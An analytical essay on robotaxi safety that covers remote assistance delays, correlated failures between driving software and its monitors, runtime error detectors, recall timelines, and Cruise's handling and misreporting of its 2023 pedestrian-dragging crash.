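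It would also help if the agent knew how the car would act on the answer. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its remote staff can see what a car intends to do. It isn't public whether Waymo's agent knew that "No" would send the car past the bus. Forty days before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo for documents on how it designs and changes its remote assistance interface, but any reply isn't public either.

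Workload is harder to assess. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) had 23 participants try three ways of guiding automated cars past roadworks, with requests from up to four cars at once. Waymo's agents take one request at a time, so the pressure on them is more likely to come from pace. The experiment also concerned ways of giving a car a route, whereas the Austin agent only had to say what was in the picture, so a better tool for drawing paths wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

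McNamara writes that Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake until the agent has retrained. These are sensible rules, but an overall score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose agents are asked whether a school bus's signals are on, and in 95 of every 100 cases they are off. An agent who always answered "No" would be right 95% of the time and very quick. To catch this, Waymo would need to score the cases where the signals are on separately, and it hasn't said whether it does.

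Practice probably helps. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed data from remote driving on the streets of Las Vegas and found that drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. Remote drivers practise controlling the car continuously, but agents get much less practice on the job at recognising the rare bus that matters, though Waymo does train its agents on replays of recorded events.

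Agents may also trust the car too much. Most requests lapse before anyone answers, so an agent could easily learn that most questions don't matter. If the agent also believes that the car will reject bad advice, but the car is built to follow the agent's answer without checking it, a wrong answer can go uncaught. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin, but it is a weakness of the arrangement.

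At May Mobility and Motional, two other companies that replied to the senator, remote staff can approve a plan that the car's software proposes. This saves time, but it makes the software's plan the default. If the software has mistaken a lump of concrete for a bag, the remote worker receives a plan to drive over a bag and has to notice the mistake.

### How far a car travels before anyone looks

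In Austin the car was standing still, so a slow answer would have done no harm. A moving car keeps travelling while it waits, and the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the length of the wait. Waymo says only that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Cruise's staff had a connection within about five seconds of the October 2023 crash, so five seconds is a reasonable assumption for the connection alone.

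In that time, a car at 8 mph travels about 18 metres and one at 40 mph about 89 metres (nearly 300 feet) before anyone can see the scene. The table adds the distance travelled during an assumed three seconds for a person to look and reply, and the distance the car needs to stop at the moderate braking rate used in section 3.

| Speed | Travelled before anyone sees the scene (5 s) | Travelled before the reply (8 s) | Further distance needed to stop |
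|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mph | 18 m | 29 m | 2 m |
| 25 mph | 56 m | 89 m | 21 m |
| 40 mph | 89 m | 143 m | 53 m |

Suppose a car at 40 mph detects a possible hazard 100 metres ahead. If it brakes immediately, it stops with 47 metres to spare and can wait as long as necessary for an answer. If it keeps its speed and asks a remote agent for help, it reaches the hazard about half a second after the connection opens. To wait for the agent's advice and still stop in time, it would have to detect the hazard 196 metres away.

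Transmission delay hardly matters when a remote worker is only advising the car, because it is a small part of a wait of several seconds. At 40 mph, a car travels less than three metres in 150 milliseconds. Delay is a serious problem when someone is steering the car remotely. Senator Markey's office emphasises the differences in delay between companies, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

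Companies differ in whether the car stops before it asks for help. In its reply, Motional says its cars come to a safe stop and then request help, and that most of these exchanges happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's cars keep driving and making their own decisions while they wait. This is fine when the car can manage without an answer, such as whether the cabin is clean, but bad when the answer determines whether the car should be moving.

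Stopping first can also do harm. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that in early 2026, a Waymo car that couldn't determine how to proceed blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain will block more ambulances. So a request is most useful when the car has stopped somewhere harmless, or has detected the hazard early enough that it doesn't need to stop yet.

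### The pole, the flood, the buses and the Cruise car

A request for help might well have prevented the crash in which a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The car was empty and moving slowly, and most people would recognise a pole on a screen. But even at 8 mph it would have travelled 18 metres before an agent saw anything, and it may have been closer than that when it turned towards the pole. It would have had to ask before starting the pullover or stop partway to ask, and stopping takes only about two metres. It would also have had to ask about its path, because an agent asked only whether the car could pull over might have said yes.

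For the car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio, stopping would have mattered far more than asking for help. It would have travelled 89 metres at the road's 40 mph limit, or 45 metres at 20 mph, before a remote agent saw the water. If it had stopped short of the water, it would have been out of immediate danger before the agent responded, and the agent could then have helped it find another way. But the depth of muddy water is hard to judge from a picture, and if the agent had called it shallow, the car might have driven in after all.

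The cars in the school bus recall had already stopped or were stopping, so an agent would have had time to answer, and the outcome would have depended on whether the answer was right. The Austin case doesn't show how often agents get this wrong, because it became public after the car broke the law, and a correct answer would have left nothing to investigate. But waiting has little downside. A school bus eventually switches off its lights, folds its arms and drives away, and the car can then go without asking an agent. Asking makes more sense if the bus hasn't moved for several minutes and may have broken down.

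The Cruise crash most clearly shows the difference between asking for help while moving and waiting for a reply. The car set off 1.83 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, staff connected within about five seconds, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. If the car had asked for advice as it moved off and the agent had needed three seconds to look and reply, the answer would have arrived at about eight seconds, when the car was already stopping because of the wheel fault. The car would have dragged her almost as far. If it had stayed still until someone replied, and the reply had been right, it wouldn't have dragged her at all.

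A careful agent would have had a good chance of answering correctly, since the left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. But Cruise employees noted the next day that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision. If that is right, an agent might have told a waiting car to pull over.

Waymo's stated design follows a similar order. McNamara writes that an alert to confirm a collision should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is meant to pull over "with or without this confirmation". The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 instead stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that an agent in Novi called 911 and only later gave the car directions to the kerb. Waymo may make an exception for collisions with people, though McNamara's letter doesn't mention one.

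## Why a car may be unable to detect its own mistake

Waiting for a human's answer helps only if something prompts the car to wait. In a silent failure nothing does, and a short argument suggests that this is more than bad luck:

1. The software calculates its help triggers from its own picture of the world, meaning the labels, positions, forecasts and scores that its earlier stages produce.
2. In a silent failure, the mistake lies in that picture or in the goals that the software applies to it.
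3. A check that starts from a mistake tends to repeat it.

If so, the triggers tend to fail just when the car needs them. A car can detect some of its own mistakes, but its checks probably miss more of them than their overall accuracy would suggest, because the car and its checks go wrong in the same scenes. That is enough to cause most of the failures that never trigger a request for help.

### Testing the premises

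No company has published how it calculates its help triggers, so the first premise is partly a guess. It fits the publicly known requests, since a Waymo car can request help with a bus's signals only after its software has registered something that might be a bus. But designers don't have to build every check this way. The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because its software detected wheel slip, which it measured without using her estimated position. That case refutes the strong version of the argument, even though the software misidentified the cause of the slip.

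The second premise fits most of the cases. The Cruise car's software recorded the wrong location for the pedestrian, the Phoenix car's software assigned the pole the wrong damage score, and the software in the cars beside school buses ranked two goals in the wrong order. The premise fits the San Antonio case less well, because that car's software had apparently flagged the floodwater.

The third premise is sometimes right. If the perception software produces identical outputs for the lump of concrete and the empty bag from section 1, no check that uses only those outputs can tell them apart. The raw camera images may still differ, though, so a check that uses them could succeed. Whether a check has any information that hasn't passed through the mistaken step therefore matters more than whether it is inside the car.

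### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose the planner gets a scene wrong with probability p. A monitor, meaning software that looks for the planner's errors, also gets the scene wrong with probability p. If r is the correlation between the two failures, then:

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² term is the probability that both fail by coincidence, and the other term is the extra probability that comes from their tendency to fail in the same scenes. With p = 0.01 and no correlation, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 scenes. With r = 0.3, both fail in about 31 of every 10,000.

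Dividing by p gives the share of the planner's errors that the monitor misses:

P(monitor misses | planner is wrong) = p + r(1 − p)

Suppose a car's planner and the monitor that checks it are each wrong in 1% of scenes. The share of the planner's errors that the monitor misses rises from 1% if their errors are independent to about 31% if the correlation between them, r, is 0.3. When errors are rare, this share is roughly equal to r, so making both components more accurate barely reduces it. If each is wrong in only one scene in 1,000 and r is still 0.3, the monitor misses 30% of the planner's errors.

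A test of the monitor's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal how many of the planner's errors it misses. In the example with p = 0.01, the monitor is right in 99% of scenes whether r is 0, 0.3 or 1. But at r = 1, which is pure common-cause failure, it misses every one of the planner's errors.

### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently, because different people would make different mistakes. N-version programming relies on this assumption. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote.

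Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

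Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Program 20, from Irvine, was right on 99.9% of all tests but failed on every one of those 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test. A monitor comparing their answers would have caught none of program 8's errors unless the two programs gave different wrong answers.

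The programmers made the same mistakes because the problem was difficult. Four of the programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors.

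The experiment doesn't support the strong version of the argument. About 80% of the individual failures happened on tests that every other program passed, though one weak program accounts for more than half of those. Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small application and does not show that N-version programming never works. When supporters of the method attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent.

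Even if modern software versions could be made more independent, proving it would be hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, because the tests would take too long. Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, but versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

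A car's planner and monitor are probably more likely to fail together than the students' programs were. Those programs all received correct data, so only the difficulty of the task linked their failures. A planner and its monitor usually also share sensors and perception software, so both can receive the same wrong data.

### Ten thousand false alarms for one failure

Missed detections are half of the problem, and false alarms are the other half. Suppose a serious failure happens once every 10 million miles, the more frequent end of Cruise's estimate for its collision defect. Suppose also that a monitor raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles, which would be an excellent rate by the standards of published research. Then:

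10,000,000 miles ÷ 1,000 miles per false alarm = 10,000 false alarms per real failure

Even if the monitor never missed a failure, only one alarm in 10,001 would be real.

Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so this would mean 4,000 false alarms a week and one real failure every two and a half weeks. Remote agents would easily have time to check the alarms, which at 30 seconds each would take up 33 of the 11,760 hours they work each week. Staying attentive would be harder, because an agent who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may dismiss the real one too.

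Asking for human help can still be worthwhile when an alarm is unlikely to be real. Cruise paid the pedestrian at least $8 million. If a human's answer would prevent such harm half the time, it is worth spending up to $400 in staff time and delay on an alarm that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being real, and a request surely costs less than that.

A monitor that triggered 10,000 false emergency stops for every crash it prevented would do as much harm as good if just one of those stops led to an equally bad crash, perhaps from behind. Asking a human for help without stopping is less risky, but the answer tends to come too late, so a question often helps only if the car stops while it waits.

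Designers can make a trigger's alarms more likely to be correct by limiting it to a specific situation. A trigger that is active only beside a stopped school bus has very few miles in which to raise a false alarm, and failures are much more common per mile there than on ordinary roads. But designers have to anticipate the situation, whereas a general monitor might catch errors nobody thought of.

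### Cameras against lidar

One reply to the argument is that a robotaxi has several kinds of sensor, so one can catch what another misses. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and noted which of them found each of 187,544 human-labelled objects.

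| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

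(The last two columns follow from the others. The miss rates are high partly because the labels include distant and hidden objects, and they say little about a commercial robotaxi, which has better sensors and combines them.)

Camera and lidar failures are correlated at every distance, and more so further away. A small, distant or half-hidden object is hard for both sensors to detect. But the correlation is far from complete. Within 10 metres, the camera found two thirds of the objects that the lidar missed.

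A second sensor can help catch objects that the first one misses. It might detect a chain that slips between a lidar's beams, or a pedestrian lying too close to the bumper for the lidar, as in the Cruise crash, where a camera still showed her legs. It would have helped much less with the Phoenix pole if both sensors detected the pole and the software then gave it the wrong score.

Cao and colleagues looked only at real objects, so they report no false-alarm rate. Their figures do show how often a simple comparison of the two detectors would flag a real object. For 24% of the objects within 10 metres, one detector found the object and the other missed it, and a car could hardly ask a human for help that often.

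The car's software combines data from its sensors and resolves disagreements between them itself. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. Combining the data makes the car's view of its surroundings more accurate on average, but it may also discard the disagreement that could have triggered a request for help.

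A car can't reliably use its camera and lidar to check each other when something outside the car disrupts both. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations.

### Disagreement and doubt inside the software

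A car could also compare several models, or measure how unsure one model is. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on research planners that turn camera images into a path. A plan counted as a collision if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds.

To test disagreement, the researchers retrained part of a planner five times from different random starting points and had the five copies vote on whether the plan would end in a collision. To test uncertainty, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the planner's network and measured how much the planned path moved. They also tried a simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path. Finally, they tested their own monitor, RiskMonitor-G, a small network that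 learns from past collisions and uses both the planner's internal signals and its predictions about other road users.

The table shows the percentage of safe moments at which each check would raise a false alarm with a planner called UniAD, calculated from the precision and collision rates that Xiong and colleagues report.

| Check | False alarms if it misses 50% of collisions | False alarms if it misses 30% |
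|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of one model | 30% | 50% |
| Vote among five models | 3% | 11% |
| Overlap rule | 3% | 26% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 3% | 10% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would score 50% and 70%. The uncertainty measure did only slightly better, and in a separate driving-simulator test it did no better than chance. The vote worked well with UniAD but badly with another planner, VAD, where it missed 30% of collisions and still raised false alarms at about half of the safe moments. The five copies were trained separately for only part of their training, so they may have shared blind spots from the rest.

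The same experiment most directly tests the argument about shared information. Xiong and colleagues separated collisions with objects the planner had detected from those with objects it had missed. With UniAD and a false-alarm rate of 10%, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with missed ones. A version without the predictions about other road users caught 57% and 12.5%, respectively. UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks, so its monitors received little information about the objects it missed.

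With VAD and a third planner, SparseDrive, the gap disappeared. RiskMonitor-G caught at least as large a share of the collisions with missed objects, around three quarters. Some trace of an undetected object evidently survived in those planners' internal signals. The weak version of the argument is therefore partly a fact about design, and a company could reduce the correlation by choosing what information reaches the monitor. (The UniAD figures rest on only about 40 collisions with missed objects, so the exact percentages are shaky, but the gap is large.)

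Braking at RiskMonitor-G's alarms also cut UniAD's collision rate in simulated emergencies from 64% to 24%. *Dual Stress* (2026) reports a similar result for a navigation system in a physics simulator. Its monitor raised the alarm before 85 collisions that other checks had missed, and braking at the alarm avoided 82 of them. The experimenters had not yet tested braking at random times, which might also have avoided some of those collisions. Still, both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't detect their own mistakes.

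A monitor that catches more dangerous episodes also raises more false alarms. In ordinary recorded driving, RiskMonitor-G missed about half of the dangerous episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and catching 71% to 84% of them meant a false alarm every 30 seconds. At 20 mph, one false alarm every two minutes is one every two thirds of a mile, about 1,500 times as frequent as one every 1,000 miles. These research planners produced a new colliding plan every 26 to 45 seconds, too often for any company to put them on the road. A robotaxi's own monitor should therefore do much better, but nobody outside the companies can say how much better.

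A detector's own confidence seems to be a particularly poor guide to what it has missed. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looked for moments when a lidar detector had overlooked a road user in the corridor ahead of the car. It first treated low confidence as a warning, which did worse than chance. The detector gives no confidence score to an object it misses. Scenes with misses also tended to be crowded, so they usually contained something else that the detector was very sure about.

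The researchers' own monitor, which used the detector's internal signals over about a second and a half, did better. When set to miss half of the detector's errors, it raised false alarms at 24% of the moments when the detector was working correctly. That rose to 76% when it was set to miss only 5% of errors. A monitor of this kind could help with an undetected chain or pedestrian, but at those rates it would work better as one of several signals than as a trigger for requesting human help.

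Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because even perfectly calibrated estimates leave some failures silent, as in section 1's example of 10,000 scenes.

### A familiar pole and an unfamiliar truck

A novelty detector measures how different a scene is from the examples used to train the software. The idea is that software is most likely to fail on things that weren't in its training, so the car should request help when its surroundings differ too much from those examples.

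This could well have helped with the pickup truck in Phoenix that was being towed backwards at an angle. It would have helped much less with the Phoenix pole, because a wooden utility pole in an alley is a very familiar object, and the software's mistake was in how much importance it gave the pole. A school bus with its stop arm out is also familiar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a model can fail on familiar inputs because of its structure or training. For example, it may never have properly learned a traffic sign that was in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that common detection methods don't even measure novelty well, because they treat high uncertainty or unusual internal features as novelty.

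Yatbaz and colleagues tried a novelty score on their lidar detector. The score missed 34% of the detector's errors and raised false alarms at about 51% of the moments without an error. Random alarms that missed the same share of errors would have gone off at 66% of those moments, so the score contained some information about errors, though not much.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested how well monitors could predict errors in a map that driving software drew from sensor data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors based on novelty scored up to 0.73. A monitor that was trained on examples of those errors and used only the software's output scored 0.83.

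Advani and colleagues also tried to predict when a planner's path would be more than two metres, on average, from the one a human took. A monitor trained on examples of such errors scored 0.87 using the planner's internal signals. A simpler monitor that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.92, and adding the internal signals brought no clear improvement. This is another point against the strong version, because a planner's errors may be fairly predictable without its internal signals, perhaps because some manoeuvres are hard. But a path two metres from the human's is often safe, so a good score here doesn't mean that the monitor would predict crashes.

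Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the useful signal concerns the software's decisions, not simply whether the scene is unusual. Their monitor learned from simulated collisions, wrong turns, and missed red lights and stop signs. With one planner, it gave a warning before half of the failures, at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of video frames. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, so this averages one frame with a false alarm for every second of safe driving.

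Such a monitor learned from traffic violations as well as crashes, so it might catch a car that is about to pass a school bus, which a novelty detector probably wouldn't. But it would need examples of that failure. *EvoEye* (2026) warns that monitors trained on a fixed set of drives may be unreliable for behaviour that is rare in those drives, and a failure nobody has noticed yet is likely to be rare in them.

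### The pedestrian and the statue

Designers can also write explicit rules that the car's perception must never break. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested one such rule in a driving simulator. If the software labelled an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it had to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

In 100 scenarios with rain, glare, fog or obstructions, the perception software failed to meet the requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The rule caught 29 of those failures, missing 6.5%, and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. These are by far the best results of any check covered here.

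They are also the easiest to get, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same requirement the monitor was checking. A hundred clean runs also can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. A tester needs about 3,000 miles without a false alarm to be 95% confident that false alarms happen less than once every 1,000 miles.

One of the monitor's successes closely resembles the Cruise crash. Glare hid a nearby pedestrian from the software for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. The Cruise car's software lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before impact. A rule that people a few feet away don't disappear might have made the car brake sooner, and could have kept it from moving again after it stopped.

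The rule caught 29 failures and missed two. In both misses, the software had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects labelled "pedestrian", so it relied on the same information as the car's response, and the wrong label disabled both.

Yang and Wang propose to close the gap with a new rule that the software must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A developer can apply that rule to recorded data that people have already labeled correctly. A car on the road can't, because it has no correct label to check its own against. A rule that works on the road would have to use something other than the label, such as whether the object walks, since statues don't.

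### Checking the goals

A car can perceive its surroundings correctly and still make a mistake because its goals are wrong. An extra sensor or measure of uncertainty would not have revealed that a Waymo car was wrong to prioritize getting out of the way over staying behind a school bus. To detect such an error, a check would need a separate specification of what the car should do.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor of roughly this kind. It predicts whether a simulated car can still complete its mission and intervenes if not. Of the 30 failures that remained in one set of tests, nine involved late or missing detection, and six involved driving into a restricted zone, much like what happened in the closed freeway lanes. More often, the monitor detected the problem but the backup controller couldn't recover from it.

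Such a monitor is only as good as the goals its designers give it. With the same ranking as Waymo's planner, it would have approved every drive past a school bus. The right ranking would have let it catch them, but designers who know that ranking can also put it straight into the planner, as Waymo eventually did. A separate check is still useful when a later update disrupts the planner's behaviour, as the August 2025 release did, but it gives little protection against a conflict that neither team has thought of.

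## How these failures came to light, and what the counts miss

The cars and their monitors missed the failures in this account. Sometimes an engineer found them in the fleet's data, but often a police officer, a school district or a passer-by with a phone noticed them. Hardly anyone outside the companies looks for these errors systematically, so the known cases are a minimum and nobody knows the true number.

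### Who noticed

Waymo found the first known event in the school bus recall through its own monitoring in September 2025. That month, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*).

The video influenced the government more than the monitoring did. NHTSA opened its October investigation after a media report of one incident, in the same month that Waymo's engineers were analysing a trend.

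Austin's school district kept its own list of incidents. Wessling's article includes a still that the district supplied, so the district had video of at least one incident. Police citations make up a further list, which overlaps only partly with the other two.

Passengers can't always report these failures, because several of the cars, including Cruise's, were empty. A witness outside may not realise that the car has done anything wrong.

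### From the first known event to the fix

The companies' recall reports contain enough dates to work out how long most of the repairs took.

| Failure | First known event | Update starts to reach cars | Update reaches the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | About 23 months later | About 24 months later |
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 9 days later | 32 days later |
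| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | Not public | Within 16 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 days later | 56 days later |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 66 days later | 79 days later |
| Floodwater | 20 April 2026 | No finished remedy public by early December | – |

(Cruise had an update ready within 31 days of its crash, but by then it had taken its driverless cars off the road.)

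The pole and pickup failures came to light quickly, probably because each involved a collision with a specific cause that engineers could reconstruct. The gate and chain failures emerged slowly, through occasional minor collisions over two years, none serious enough on its own to compel action.

Waymo decided to send out a fix for the school bus failures 38 days after the first known event, according to the recall report NHTSA published. The fleet had probably driven about 13 million miles between that event and the first car's update, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, 15 days after the last car received the new software.

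Restricting where the cars go is much faster than repairing them, because it doesn't require finding the fault. NHTSA (2026) records that every affected car had the interim limits on driving near floods by 20 April, the day of the San Antonio incident.

The table measures each delay from the first event that somebody noticed. In the Phoenix pole crash and the Cruise drag, the faulty software had in each case already been in use for about two years, which the table doesn't count. The table also doesn't show whether a fix worked. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after updates meant to address both problems.

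### What remote staff saw and headquarters didn't know

At Cruise, remote staff in Arizona witnessed the failure as it happened. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and Koopman concludes that the staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When the emergency crews arrived, they used the car's connection to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

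Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco classed it as "Sev-1", the level for minor collisions. The team apparently relied on a description from remote assistance, though the remote staff knew that someone was hurt. Koopman finds no explanation for the mismatch. One contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise did not raise the crash to "Sev-0", which Luu describes as the level for moderate to major injuries or a death, until 11:31 p.m., two hours after it happened.

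Cruise then called up to 200 more employees into a virtual "war room". Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan that hit the woman first, and the employees concentrated on correcting them. Staff drafted a line for reporters saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. They didn't yet know it had moved again.

Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, reported at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths, with the pedestrian apparently underneath. Wood had worked this out from the data on the remote session. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had watched it live more than six hours earlier, but nobody there had told headquarters. Cruise doesn't seem to have interviewed those staff until 10 October. A full video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system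 sent no notification until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later.

Remote staff caught what the car missed, but the people who could have corrected the classification or briefed officials properly didn't hear about it from them. Having people monitor the car may therefore not be enough to make up for what it misses.

### Letting the video speak for itself

According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise released in January 2024, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. The car's second movement appears as the "biggest issue" in notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting. But Cruise's staff did not raise it with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or the mayor's office. They planned to play the full video and answer any questions that followed.

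The video was a poor way to disclose the dragging. It was silent and showed nine camera views at once, with the dragging visible in only one. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise's vice president for global government affairs, who helped present the video to the mayor's office, said she hadn't noticed it. Wood was also playing the video over a home internet connection that kept freezing. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* adds that some of the staff giving these briefings first learned of the dragging while watching the video with officials.

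San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the video play without interruption that afternoon. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and a proper discussion followed. After the earlier DMV meeting, one senior employee had written to another that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement.

Cruise's leaders decided the same morning not to amend their public statement, and staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop. *Forbes* appears to have been first to report the dragging, on 6 October, after hearing of it from a San Francisco politician. The DMV said it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

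### The question of intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and also showed it to the city's agencies. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been unlikely to share the evidence with several other agencies that might tell the DMV.

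The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Smith also thinks the worst deception was of the public. In Smith's reading, the details in the report show that misleading the press became intentional at some point, but its conclusions are milder than those details warrant.

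Koopman questions the explanation for an omission in Cruise's written reports to NHTSA. The first report, filed the day after the crash, left out the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to a paralegal working with little oversight. But Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging. The next report, eight days later, also left it out. Cruise included it in a third report on 2 November, after General Motors had urged the company to be more thorough.

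These written reports later became the basis of a criminal charge. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to a $500,000 fine in exchange for a deferred prosecution. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024).

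The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, and it probably deserves more weight. A company may admit to things in a settlement to avoid a trial, but the law firm explicitly called its finding provisional. The finding also relied heavily on the video, and sending a complete video doesn't make a false written report true.

The omission also affects counts of failures. A researcher who relied on Cruise's first two written reports would have found a collision that a human driver had started, but not the silent failure, in which the car drove off with a woman underneath it.

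### What counts as a crash

Companies must file those reports under a standing order NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi also counts as involved if its driving contributed to someone else's crash.

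This is how the order would apply to some of the events described so far, and to a few invented ones:

| Event | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Yes, within five days |
| An empty robotaxi hits and damages a pole | Yes, by the middle of the next month, or within five days if the car needs towing |
| A robotaxi brushes a chain and leaves no damage | No |
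| Another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and no injury | No |
| A robotaxi passes a loading school bus and hits nobody | No |
| A robotaxi drives through closed freeway lanes and hits nothing | No |

NHTSA's crash-reporting requirements have a new exemption for stationary robotaxis. The previous version covered every crash of a car with an automated driving system, according to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. NHTSA also dropped its one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, because companies usually contact it right away about noteworthy ones. It expects the changes to cut the paperwork from about 31,300 hours a year to 19,200.

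Most of this seems reasonable. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on the fifth day, according to NHTSA (2026). A robotaxi that another vehicle bumps at a red light has usually made no mistake. The counts also leave out every violation without a crash, which is a larger gap and existed before the amendment.

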